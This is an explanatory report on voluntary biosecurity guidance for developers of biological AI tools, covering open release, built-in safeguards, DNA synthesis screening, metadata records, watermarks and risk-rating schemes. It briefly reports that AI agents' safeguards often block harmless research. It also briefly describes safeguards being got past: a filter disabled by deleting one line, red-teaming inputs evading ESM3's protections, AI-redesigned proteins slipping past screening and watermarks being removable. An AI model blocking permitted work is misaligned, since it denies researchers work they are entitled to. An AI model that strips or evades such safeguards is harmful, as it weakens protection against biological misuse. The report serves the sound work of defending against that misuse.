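# Codes of Conduct and Guidance from Biosecurity Organizations for Developers of AI Biodesign Tools

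## What are biological AI tools, and who writes guidance for their developers?

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, to produce predictions, insights or designs. Scientists use them to develop vaccines, drugs, enzymes and crops. Some of the same abilities could help someone trying to cause biological harm. Since 2023, a small group of nonprofits, think tanks and research funders has published guidance for the tools' developers, most of it voluntary.

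### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Structure prediction tools work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, drew wide attention in 2020 when it accurately predicted the structures of about 90 percent of the sequences in its test (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, 2023). With protein design tools like RFdiffusion, the user specifies a property, such as the ability to bind to a particular target in the body, and the tool proposes sequences that should have it. Genome models work on DNA much as language models work on text. One of them, Evo, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Together AI, makes predictions about the functions of DNA, RNA and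 proteins.

Authors disagree about which models count as biodesign tools. Carter and colleagues use the term only for models that produce designs, which excludes AlphaFold2, while *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) includes it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) uses the wider term "biological AI tool", which covers both design models and models like AlphaFold2, including many that add little to biosecurity risk.

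Frontier language models, the leading general-purpose systems such as Claude and GPT, learn mostly from human writing, and anyone who can type a question can use one. Biological AI tools have mostly served specialists, who must then test the output in a laboratory. These tools are also far smaller. Moulange and colleagues compared GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million to train, with RoseTTAFold, a popular structure prediction tool. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on eight graphics chips, or about $10,000 at 2023 prices. Larger tools have appeared since, but even the biggest biology-specific training runs use roughly a hundredth of the computing used to train a frontier model, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models. Universities built most of the surveyed models, while a few companies dominate frontier language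 models.

Specialists are becoming less necessary for operating biological AI tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes researchers giving general directions to an AI agent, which then writes and runs the code that operates the tools. The experts interviewed for the scan complained that the agents' safeguards often block harmless work.

### Code, data, weights and open release

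A developer can share a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms, the training data are what it learned from, and the weights are the numbers it learned. The code and weights together make up the finished model. Carter and Butchello explain what others can do with these parts. Code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge the work. With code and training data, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. With code and weights, that person can skip the training and immediately run the model, adapt it to new tasks and pass it on, all without oversight.

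That person can also remove any safeguards the developer built in. Moulange and colleagues note, for example, that deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The developer also cannot take back an open release. Deleting the files from their original web page does not remove the copies on other people's computers or the models others have built from them. Epoch AI found 58 models adapted from a single openly available family of protein language models, ESM-2.

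The alternative is an API, an interface through which people send requests to a model that stays on its developer's or host's computers. The developer can monitor how people use the tool, keep the safeguards in place and cut off a user. Many companies combine the two approaches. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold3 through Google DeepMind's interface, but only users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research.

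Such arrangements are rare across the field. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through an API, while 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. Open weights were available for 23%, fewer than the field's reputation for openness might suggest. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted most of the data from published papers and researchers checked only a small share by hand.

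### The concern, and the check that comes later

Carter and Butchello illustrate the worry with vaccine research. A tool that vaccine developers use to assess how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads, could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Something made for a good purpose that could also be used for a bad one is usually called "dual-use."

The size of the danger is still uncertain. Moulange and colleagues (2023) knew of no public record of anyone using these tools to make a biological weapon, and they expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically skilled groups, such as state weapons programs. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) reported that it was still unclear what harm the tools could do, which kinds of people could use them effectively and how easily a design could be made physically.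 In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that researchers should understand the capability better before anyone regulates it. Her argument is stronger against binding rules than against voluntary guidance, which is easier to revise. Waiting also carries a risk, because a developer who openly releases a tool in the meantime cannot recall it.

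A digital design does no harm until someone makes it, which often means ordering synthetic DNA. Many companies that sell DNA check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, a practice called synthesis screening. Much of the guidance for tool developers is based on the assumption that screening will catch some of the misuse that safeguards on the tools miss.

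Screening software has traditionally checked for similarity to known harmful sequences, and researchers have shown that AI tools can redesign harmful proteins into variants that the software misses. NTI reported in September 2026 that after a joint effort to patch the software, detection rose to 72% on average, and to 97% for the variants most likely to still function. Screening is also partly voluntary, because US requirements do not apply to the whole private market, according to a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

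### Who writes the guidance, and who pays

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has written the most guidance for these developers. Its biology program is called NTI | bio. In 2004 NTI paid for a US National Academies study that named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", an idea that became part of US oversight of dual-use research.

NTI's main venue for AI is the AIxBio Global Forum, a standing group of more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts. The members listed on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page come from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and universities in China, India, Jordan and Nigeria, among other places. Working groups do the detailed work. The first two, on safeguards for biodesign tools and on forecasting and assessing risks, drew more than 50 experts when they met in autumn 2024,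 according to Teran's account for *NTI*. In summer 2026, NTI and the Beijing-based group Concordia AI added a third, which aims to make the results of biological capability tests comparable between organizations and countries.

Four other organizations appear throughout this literature:

- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank. It produced an early classification of biological AI tools by what they can do and how mature they are, which Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, introduced in 2023.
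- RAND is an American nonprofit research institution with a European arm. It worked with CLTR on the Global Risk Index, which rates 57 tools for their potential for misuse.
- The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) grew out of NTI's work and now distributes screening software to DNA providers. NTI secured the philanthropic money for its initial operating costs.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research center, has pressed for national rules on the most advanced biological models.

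Their guidance is based mainly on expert judgment. For the 2023 report, Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 people, then discussed preliminary findings with them and others at a virtual workshop. The 2024 paper drew on more than 20 interviews and a workshop. Carter and Butchello began with six interviews about cases in which developers or funders had restricted, or considered restricting, access to a tool or database. They then interviewed 15 more people about a first version of their framework and circulated a full draft before a workshop in September 2025. None of the three publications claims a consensus among the people consulted.

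RAND also relies on workshops. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a two-day meeting at which 22 participants worked in small teams on ways to reduce risk. The Global Risk Index is more systematic. RAND Europe's slides from an Asia Centre for Health Security seminar (ACHS, 2026) describe a repeatable procedure that starts with defining categories and searching for tools and ends with a composite score for each tool.

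Philanthropy pays for much of this work. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on preventing pandemics, supported both of NTI's papers on safeguards and access. Fidelity Charitable also supported the 2024 paper and was the sole supporter of the 2023 report. In August 2024, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave CLTR £4 million to cover three years, according to its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*. Its list of biosecurity grants also includes one to the Johns Hopkins center.

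Sentinel Bio also commissioned Epoch AI's survey, the main source on how many developers use safeguards, and Sentinel Bio's chief executive sits on the AIxBio Global Forum. One funder has therefore paid for leading pieces of guidance and for the best count of how widely developers follow such advice. This funding is not evidence of bias in the guidance or the survey. Outsiders can download and check most of Epoch AI's database, but they have to request the entries on safeguards.

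The overlap in people may matter more. Cassidy Nelson of CLTR commented on NTI's 2026 paper, Richard Moulange later wrote policy papers for CLTR, and Nicole Wheeler, a co-author of NTI's first two reports, is a member of the Forum. Because of these ties, agreement among the documents carries less weight than it would if they came from unconnected people.

### From the 2023 proposals to 2026

NTI published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* in October 2023, timed to the British government's AI Safety Summit. The report covered language models, biodesign tools and automated laboratories. Carter and colleagues recommended that developers test their models and limit harmful outputs, that governments require synthesis screening by law, and that an international "AI-Bio Forum" work out best practices. They were less sure how to handle access to biodesign tools, and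 listed it among the questions that still needed research.

Moulange and colleagues took up biological design tools on their own a few weeks later, in a paper for a machine learning workshop. Governments were then drafting rules with language models in mind, and the paper gives four reasons why such rules would fit these tools badly:

- Nobody had a settled way to tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one.
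- Controls on advanced chips would miss models that need so few of them.
- The developers were scattered across academic and start-up laboratories in many countries, so a regulator could not simply deal with a handful of companies.
- Scientists expected open release, which lets users get around safeguards.

The paper listed 25 possible measures and identified seven as especially promising, including tests for dangerous capabilities, controlled access, customer checks and synthesis screening. It noted that some of the 25 would not work for a model with open weights.

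The forum that NTI had proposed first met in 2024. NTI reported that one participant warned that the benefits of AI would take investment but "the risks will come for free". That same year, protein designers published their own pledge, the community commitments. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center and her colleagues called for national rules on advanced biological models that could pose high-consequence threats, whether or not the models were publicly funded. In November, NTI's paper on safeguards proposed pilot projects. In 2025, more than 35 experts joined the forum in a public statement, which NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* describes as a call for urgent action.

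By 2026 the guidance had become more practical. In January, Carter and Butchello answered the question left open in 2023 with a scheme that sets access to a tool according to its level of risk. RAND is turning the Global Risk Index into a continuously updated observatory, and its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned calculator that developers can use to assess their own models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that in August RAND also set out nine broader measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for biological tools and datasets.

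### Which documents bind anyone

Writers often speak of all this material as "guidelines", but it comes in four forms with different force.

A code of conduct is a promise people make about their own behavior. The protein designers' community commitments are the main example for tool developers. Among funders, Sentinel Bio, the Global Health Security Fund and CEPI, which finances vaccine development, have signed NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, a pledge to review the research they pay for. Signatories to a code take on a moral obligation and risk their reputations if they break it, but they face no legal penalty.

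A technical framework gives developers a method for a task such as rating a tool or deciding who may use it. Carter and Butchello call their guidance "not prescriptive" and expect different communities to adapt it. RAND likewise says its calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

Policy recommendations are for governments, and developers don't have to follow them unless a government acts on them. Two examples are *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, which Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote for CLTR, and the Johns Hopkins proposal for national rules.

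A grant condition is binding because the money depends on it. CEPI (2026) tells its awardees in a form that it may require outside experts to evaluate a tool of high or uncertain risk, and may require managed access, which means admitting only users who meet stated criteria. The form also refers awardees to NTI's paper on safeguards and to the risk levels in the CLTR and RAND index. In this way, documents that are voluntary for everyone else can become part of what a funder expects. The US government announced a similar condition in 2024, under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. Such conditions apply only to people who accept the money, and a developer with other sources of income can turn it down.

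## Which safeguards are developers asked to build into a tool?

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a November 2024 NTI paper by Carter and colleagues, gives the most detailed answer. It describes four kinds of built-in safeguard. A developer can leave hazardous data out of training, train the model to avoid certain content, screen users' requests and the resulting designs, or attach to each design a record of how the user made it. The paper mostly concerns protein design tools, the most mature biodesign tools at the time, and leaves open how well each safeguard would work on other kinds.

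Interviewees and June 2024 workshop participants included protein designers, biosecurity specialists, and staff from Google DeepMind and Twist Bioscience. Many doubted that leaving out data would work, while most liked attaching records to designs. Because anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safeguards, NTI pairs these measures with managed access, which would let only approved users obtain the full model.

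### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Leaving the genomes of dangerous viruses out of a model's training data should make it worse at predicting or designing anything closely related to them. The experts' main objection was that biodesign models are meant to work on cases outside their training data, so a model that can design new proteins may also be able to infer what was left out from related material. Carter and colleagues expect this to happen most where pathogens and harmless organisms have similar sequences or functions. Interviewees also worried that a smaller training set would make the tools worse at legitimate work.

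The paper's main example is the first version of Evo, whose developers left viruses known to infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Evo still did well on a wide range of tasks, including some beyond the types of data it was trained on. This is weak evidence that the exclusion did little harm to performance, since Carter and colleagues cite no version of Evo trained on the full data for comparison. Nobody had tested Evo on tasks involving the missing viruses, so it was unknown whether the exclusion reduced the risk. Excluding data before release also doesn't stop others from training the model on it later, and someone did fine-tune Evo on a virus that infects humans.

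The developers of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold2, tested generalization more directly by withholding broad groups of protein shapes from training. This had only a limited effect on the model's performance on those shapes. Carter and colleagues conclude that leaving out data may not stop a model from developing the related abilities. That is reasonable for structure prediction, since all proteins fold according to similar rules, but it is less clear that the result applies to whole viruses. How a virus spreads or causes disease depends on much more than the shapes of its proteins, and a model may not be able to work that out from data on harmless organisms.

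Later work on ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, also suggests caution about relying on measures a developer takes before release. *SafeProtein* (2025) describes automated red-teaming, a search for inputs that get past a protein model's protections. The search succeeded against ESM3 in up to 70% of attempts. That figure is the maximum for one attack method, and it does not by itself show how much difference the choice of training data made.

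A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the hazardous data and one without. Carter and colleagues recommended a pilot project of this kind, in which biosecurity experts and a tool developer would choose the data to exclude and then measure how much the exclusion reduced useful performance and accuracy on harmful outputs. Many of the experts expected the project to repeat earlier work and show little benefit. The results could also draw attention to dangerous uses of tools that people had thought harmless, and at least one interviewee said such research belonged only in private or classified settings.

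### Training a model to avoid or unlearn content

Developers can also train the model on examples of what it should avoid. In adversarial training, the model learns to produce good designs for harmless requests and either nothing or nonsense for risky ones. In selective prediction, a separate part of the model uses examples of undesirable outputs to learn when to abstain. This decision is made inside the model, whereas a conventional refusal comes from a separate check that applies fixed rules.

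Carter and colleagues think these methods, which directly mark the structures to avoid, may prevent harmful outputs more effectively than data exclusion. Removing hazardous proteins from the training data won't accomplish much if a model can learn how they fold from harmless ones.

The difficulty is specifying what to avoid. Anthropic trained its language model Claude with written principles, which the model uses to give feedback on its own answers. Developers of protein design tools had no comparable rules in 2024. Experts disagreed about what the rules should include, and a detailed description of dangerous structures could help the people it was meant to stop, a problem biosecurity specialists call an information hazard. Better training techniques would not remove these obstacles, because they all require a definition of the risk.

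### Screening requests and designs

Screening adds a check without changing the model. Software compares each design with a database of sequences, structures or functions from pathogens and toxins, and the tool either withholds designs that match or flags them for a person to review. DNA manufacturers already screen orders in a similar way, and Carter and colleagues suggest starting from the databases behind the Common Mechanism, the screening software that IBBIS distributes.

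Few protein design tools have had such a check. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design*, a 2025 proposal for testing models that design binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), describes current models as unable to refuse requests and as treating harmless and hazardous ones alike. In a 2025 test, *ProtGPT2 is Not Biosecure by Default*, researchers gave a protein model more than 200 types of input, including toxin sequences, computer code and malformed text, and it accepted them all. Accepting computer code shows that the model lacked even a basic input check, but accepting a toxin sequence does not show that it can produce a working toxin. The researchers proposed a simple filter that blocks malformed inputs and flags unstable cases.

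Checking for dangerous designs is much harder. The database of threats would have to be shared with many scattered developers, which would worsen the information hazard, particularly if it included threats that aren't widely known. Predicting a protein's function from its sequence is also an unsolved problem, so Carter and colleagues suggest screening for families of sequences that share a harmful function as a more manageable step.

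The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) recommends that developers screen prompts and generated sequences for hazardous function as well as similarity to known threats. But the methods for judging function may not be ready. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) examines software that predicts whether two proteins will interact, which could help identify a harmful viral protein. It concludes that these predictions are often too inaccurate for biosecurity use. Its benchmark covered thirteen well-studied pairs of viral proteins and human receptors.

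NTI's own screening method avoids part of this problem by checking the request instead of the design. Someone using a binder design tool must specify the protein the binder should attach to. The design may be unlike anything in nature, but the target is usually a known protein. Yassif, Teran and Palmer explain in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that the method uses a protein language model to turn the target's sequence into numbers that partly capture its function. The software can then flag targets that are important to human health before the tool designs anything.

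This clever simplification limits the method to tools that design binders, and makes it depend on a list of potentially harmful targets that Yassif and colleagues say still needs work. Many proteins important to human health are also drug targets, so much legitimate research could trigger a flag. Somebody would then have to find out who the user is and what the binder is for. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the method with programs that give trusted users wider access.

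Another approach is to put the check in the software that an AI agent uses to operate biological tools. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes such a system for writing genomes, which screens a design before releasing any laboratory protocol. The screen reads information declared about the design in set fields. It distinguishes designs with no checkable information from those in which it found no hazard, so a blank form does not count as a pass. In a trial, the system gave the expected verdict on all eight designs, though the researchers acknowledge that this is far too few to certify anything.

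### A signed record of how a design came about

A DNA manufacturer that receives an unfamiliar sequence can contact the customer, which takes time and money, or fill the order without knowing what the sequence does. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* describes the current response as "a patchwork of case-by-case decisions." It proposes using metadata, a record of which tools the customer used, what they changed and in what order.

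NTI worked out the details with Lattice Automation, a company that makes software for biological design. Their white paper, NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The design tool logs each operation, along with the user, the time and the resulting change.
2. When the user exports the design, the tool calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the checksum in the record and signs or encrypts the record so that the user can't edit it.
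3. The user orders DNA in the usual way. If the manufacturer can't judge the sequence on its own, it asks for the record.
4. The manufacturer verifies the record and recalculates the checksum. If the two checksums differ, the record does not belong to that design and the manufacturer rejects it.
5. If they match, the manufacturer can reverse the logged changes one at a time and look at earlier versions of the design.

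The record is a separate file from the design, so tool makers can keep sending sequences in their existing formats, and companies worried about trade secrets can leave the sequence out of the record. For example, a record could state that the user deleted a certain stretch without revealing what was in it. Withholding this information limits what the manufacturer can check, though, because a reviewer can't restore an earlier version, as in the last step, without knowing what the user removed.

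The experts in the 2024 project broadly supported the idea, partly because a standard record would also help scientists reproduce a design and credit the people who made it. This gives developers a reason to adopt it besides biosecurity, whereas the other built-in safeguards benefit them much less.

To work across many tools, the standard has to specify how they encrypt the record, how they track changes, and exactly what they calculate the checksum from. Otherwise, two programs might save the same sequence, one in capital letters and the other in lower case, and get different checksums, so that a genuine record would look false. The white paper also assumes that nobody has tampered with the software that creates or reads the record. That is easier to ensure for a tool on a company's servers than for one on a customer's own computer.

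Even a genuine record shows only what someone did with a tool, so the manufacturer still has to infer why. Carter and colleagues wanted a pilot project to test whether users could hide their purpose within a set of design instructions. Manufacturers also couldn't infer much from a missing record, at least until most design tools produce one.

### Watermarks and the 2025 call for built-in safeguards

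In June 2025, *Nature Biotechnology* published a call for built-in safeguards in generative AI tools for biology. *SafeProtein*, the study that tested ESM3, cites it. Since the call, researchers have tested several kinds of built-in safeguard, including the request filters described above, and have made the most visible progress on watermarks.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the design that someone with the right key can detect. It can survive where a separate record might get lost. Several three-letter stretches of DNA can stand for the same amino acid, so in one method, software swaps one for another without changing the protein. *Securing the Language of Life*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, introduces a watermark of this kind and another that carries over from the DNA to the protein made from it.

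Google DeepMind has tested a watermark in physical proteins. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced methods for marking both protein sequences and predicted structures. For sequences, an algorithm slightly biases the choice of amino acids. DeepMind made binders for three targets in the laboratory, and the watermarked versions performed as well as the unwatermarked ones, according to *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026). That result matters because few researchers would accept a safeguard that made their proteins work less well. However, the test covered only three targets and one kind of protein.

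To watermark predicted structures, DeepMind fine-tuned a small part of AlphaFold3 to build the watermark into the model's weights, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *生物安全领域里程碑* (2026). The structures then carry the mark no matter who runs the model. In 2024, Carter and colleagues suggested a similar approach for openly released tools, making a safeguard and the tool's useful functions depend on each other so that removing one would break the other. They thought this would take considerable skill to defeat, but that it needed more research and testing.

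NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* proposes using watermarks to reassure DNA manufacturers. If developers add them only to tools that have other safeguards, a watermark gives the manufacturer some reason to think a sequence is safe. The watermark doesn't itself prevent anyone from designing something harmful, so its value depends on those other safeguards, most of which are at an early stage. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* also warned that the AI technologies that add watermarks can remove them. An order with its watermark removed would lack that reassurance, but it would look like the many unmarked orders that manufacturers will receive from honest customers.

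### Which pilot projects have gone ahead

The 2024 paper recommended seven pilot projects. Three concerned built-in safeguards: screening with refusals, signed metadata, and the experiment on training data. The other four concerned access and included a shared web platform for protein design tools and a written framework for deciding who may use a tool. When the paper came out, NTI announced it would pursue pilot projects itself.

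NTI has finished the written framework, which Carter and Butchello published in January 2026. The metadata project, now called the Biodesign Metadata Security Standard, has produced a draft standard and open-source software that developers can add to their tools. NTI described it in September 2026 as still in development. NTI has also shared what Yassif and colleagues call a "very early version" of its screening method for binder design tools. In early 2026 Yassif listed the metadata standard and the screening method as NTI's technical safeguards. She said NTI would next define risk tiers for models and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

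NTI has made early versions of two of the three built-in safeguards it wanted to try. For metadata, Carter and colleagues also wanted to know whether DNA manufacturers could interpret the records and whether they made follow-up checks faster or slower. The 2025 white paper set out eleven measures of success, including a red-teaming exercise and a requirement that the system cause no more missed threats or false alarms than existing screening. It left the evaluation for later work with DNA manufacturers and tool developers.

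The plan for screening included attempts to get around the check, followed by a trial at a company that designs proteins for paying clients. Such a company has a strong financial reason to fill every order, so the trial would show how many false alarms a business would tolerate. Yassif and colleagues explain how NTI's method works but don't report how many risky requests it catches or how many harmless ones it flags, and a developer would need both figures to decide whether to install it.

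## How should a developer judge a tool's potential for misuse?

Safeguards take effort to build and can hinder legitimate research, so a developer first has to judge whether a tool is risky enough to need them. Two published methods are the most helpful. The Global Risk Index, which CLTR and RAND Europe released in September 2025, rates existing tools by what they could do and how easily people can get them. NTI's four-level scale, published in January 2026, adapts part of the Index so developers can rate their own tools.

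An easier approach would be to judge a tool by the computing power used to train it. According to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, computing power strongly predicts a chatbot's capability, which is the justification for reporting rules that cover only the largest chatbots. GovAI considers it an open question whether the same holds for biological AI tools, since some of the best need little computing power.

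The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out that different tools matter at different points in the "risk chain", the series of steps between wanting to cause biological harm and doing so. A protein design tool might help someone design a harmful agent, while a simulation tool might reduce the testing the agent needs. Developers cannot tell from a model's size where it matters in this chain, so both methods begin with what the tool does.

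### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the RAND Europe seminar slides, breaks the procedure into six steps:

1. The researchers defined eight categories of tool: viral vector design, protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genetic modification and genome design, pathogen property prediction, host–pathogen interaction prediction, immune system modeling and vaccine design, and experimental design, simulation and automation.
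2. They searched for tools in these categories and found 1,131. Of these, 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a further targeted search.
3. They shortlisted 367 tools that might have leading capabilities, then picked 57 to represent a range of tasks, model types and misuse-relevant capabilities.
4. They recorded when and where each of the 57 came out and which parts of the risk chain it could affect.
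5. They assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, along with its maturity and availability.
6. They combined these assessments into a composite score.

Misuse-relevant capability is what a tool could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. The Index describes possible misuse scenarios for each category, which Carter and Butchello adapted for NTI. For example, the protein engineering scenarios include making toxins more harmful, and the automation scenarios include checking production results without human expertise. Maturity and availability cover whether the tool is ready to use and who can obtain it.

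Of the 57 tools, 13 received a Red rating, meaning the researchers recommend action. RAND describes these tools as of high concern and says several have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

The 13 tools rated Red are nearly a quarter of the 57 assessed, but the researchers deliberately chose those 57 from among the most advanced tools. The 13 make up only about 1% of the 1,131 biological AI tools that the search found. The true share could be higher, because some of the tools they didn't assess might also have earned a Red rating.

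Over 60% of the Red tools are open source, which is the finding that has attracted most attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 61.5%, or 8 of the 13, and describes them as fully open source. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to restrict these tools now. But the percentage is weak evidence that open developers tend to build riskier models. Availability is part of the composite score, so an open tool is more likely to be Red than an equally capable one that few people can obtain.

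The ratings will also go out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers were spread across 24 countries. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, which is one of its reasons for planning the Risk Index Observatory.

### NTI's four risk levels

NTI's scale asks less of the person using it. A developer finds the tool's category, reads the misuse scenarios for that category and considers how far the tool could help bring any of them about. The developer then checks for three additional risk factors:

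- **New experimental data.** The developers trained or validated the model on laboratory data that isn't publicly available. Pathogen data are a bottleneck for this kind of model, so new data may give it abilities that other tools lack.
- **Novel designs.** The model can produce working designs for molecules very different from those in nature. Laboratory confirmation that such designs work is a reason for a higher rating.
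- **Generality.** The model works across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

Carter and Butchello also provide an example for each level, against which developers can compare their own tools:

| Risk level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules |
| 2, low | A general model trained on large, diverse collections of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation |
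| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that they evade existing immunity, but that is unlikely to work for other viruses |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |

These examples show that a developer can't judge a tool just by counting risk factors. The Level 2 model is by far the most general of the four. The Level 3 model is specialized, but it is rated higher because it designs viruses with a property that would be worrying in a more dangerous virus. Generality matters more once there is evidence that a model can do something harmful.

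The biggest difference from the Index is that NTI bases a tool's risk level on capability alone, while the Index also counts availability toward the score. NTI then uses the risk level to decide how widely a developer should share the tool. This makes NTI's scale better suited to tools that haven't been released yet. For example, a powerful model kept behind an API might get a moderate composite score on the Index because its availability is limited. The developer might take that score as a sign that releasing the weights would be safe, but the release would make the model more available and so raise the score.

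*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sets its tiers by a third combination of criteria: capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of the biological function involved. It treats a tier as dependent on context, since the same capability could support ordinary drug research in one setting and serious misuse in another. The review describes its tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system, and the same caution applies to NTI's levels.

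### How new laboratory data can change a rating

A hypothetical university team wants to help vaccine developers keep up with a changing virus. It trains a model on public genome sequences to predict how new variants might behave. The model covers one family of viruses, doesn't design anything, and hasn't been tested in a laboratory.

The tool belongs in the pathogen property prediction category, whose misuse scenarios include identifying characteristics that could make a pathogen more harmful. The model could in principle help with that, so Level 1 looks too low. Level 2 seems reasonable because the tool has none of the three additional risk factors (its training data were already public, it produces no designs, and it isn't general) and nobody has shown that its predictions are accurate.

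The team then gets a grant to improve the model. It tests many variants in the laboratory, retrains the model on the results, and repeats this several times. The architecture and intended use haven't changed, but the model now contains information that other people can't get from public databases, and the team has evidence that its predictions are good. Carter and Butchello say that pathogen data produced at larger scale, or in repeated cycles linked to a model's development, might justify a high rating. If the virus is a high-risk pathogen, the tool now closely resembles their Level 4 example. If the virus rarely makes anyone seriously ill and the model's predictions don't carry over to more dangerous ones, Level 3 is easier to defend.

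New data do not always have this effect. A team that made thousands of new measurements of a laundry detergent enzyme would also have experimental data that nobody else had, but the misuse scenarios would still barely apply. Developers can use the risk factors to adjust a judgment about misuse-relevant capability, but not to replace it.

Carter and Butchello recommend considering the risk factors before training, so that a team expecting to reach Level 3 or 4 can plan and budget for an API. A team that waits until publication may already have promised its funder or a journal that it will release everything. In this example, the improvements that make the model more useful to vaccine developers also raise its risk level, which the team could have foreseen when it applied for the grant.

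### Would two raters agree?

A more cautious rater could give the university team's first model Level 3 because it was trained on pathogen data and deals with the properties that worry biosecurity specialists. NTI's guidance doesn't rule this out. It says that each risk factor "may" or "might" justify a higher level, but doesn't specify how many factors should raise a rating or by how much. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning levels and describe their approach as a starting point.

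Even choosing a tool's category can be difficult. The *biosecurity statements repository*, a public list compiled by Shiying He and PT Nhean, uses categories partly adapted from the Index. It classifies AlphaFold3 as potentially both a protein design tool and a small biomolecule design tool, with some ability to predict pathogen properties. A rater who considered only one of these categories would miss some of the relevant misuse scenarios.

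Several of the scenarios refer to agents with "significant weaponization or harm potential", and a protein designer and a former weapons inspector could easily disagree about which agents qualify. The developer of a broad model could also find support in the published literature for either a low rating or a high one. NTI places its example of a broad model without experimental validation at Level 2, while *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a broad protein model, belongs in the European Union's legal category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These positions don't directly contradict each other, since NTI didn't rate ESM3 and the EU's category has its own legal criteria.

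Measuring how much raters disagree would take fairly little effort. Two groups could independently rate the same tools from the same descriptions, and someone else could compare the results. Zakaria calls the Index's procedure repeatable but reports no figures for agreement between raters. Any such figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two raters assigned Red, Amber and no-action ratings at random, in the Index's proportions, they would agree on about 38% of tools (0.23² + 0.26² + 0.51²), so agreement on half the tools would be only about 12 percentage points better than chance.

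Under NTI's framework, only Level 1 tools should go to everyone with their code, data and weights. Nobody can undo such a release, so it matters especially when two raters disagree about whether a tool is Level 1 or Level 2. When in doubt, it makes sense to start with the higher level, because a developer can relax restrictions later.

Structured discussion among experts can also narrow the differences. In 2025, RAND published a Delphi study of the theoretical limits of AI-enabled pathogen design. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This could make ratings more consistent, but they could still be wrong, especially if the experts share the same assumptions.

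### Capability and the likelihood of harm

A tool with an alarming capability may still add little to the risk of an attack, because the person using it would also need a motive, materials, laboratory skills and enough time to get past many other obstacles. Carter and Butchello therefore define risk as depending on both a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and the likelihood that someone would successfully use it to cause harm, though their levels mainly measure capabilities.

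The Index partly covers the likelihood of misuse, since an attacker is less likely to benefit from a tool that is unfinished or that they can't obtain. But a tool's maturity and availability don't show who might want to misuse it or whether they could carry out the remaining steps. A Red rating is therefore best understood as a reason to investigate further, and Zakaria presents the Index as a way to decide which tools need a deeper assessment.

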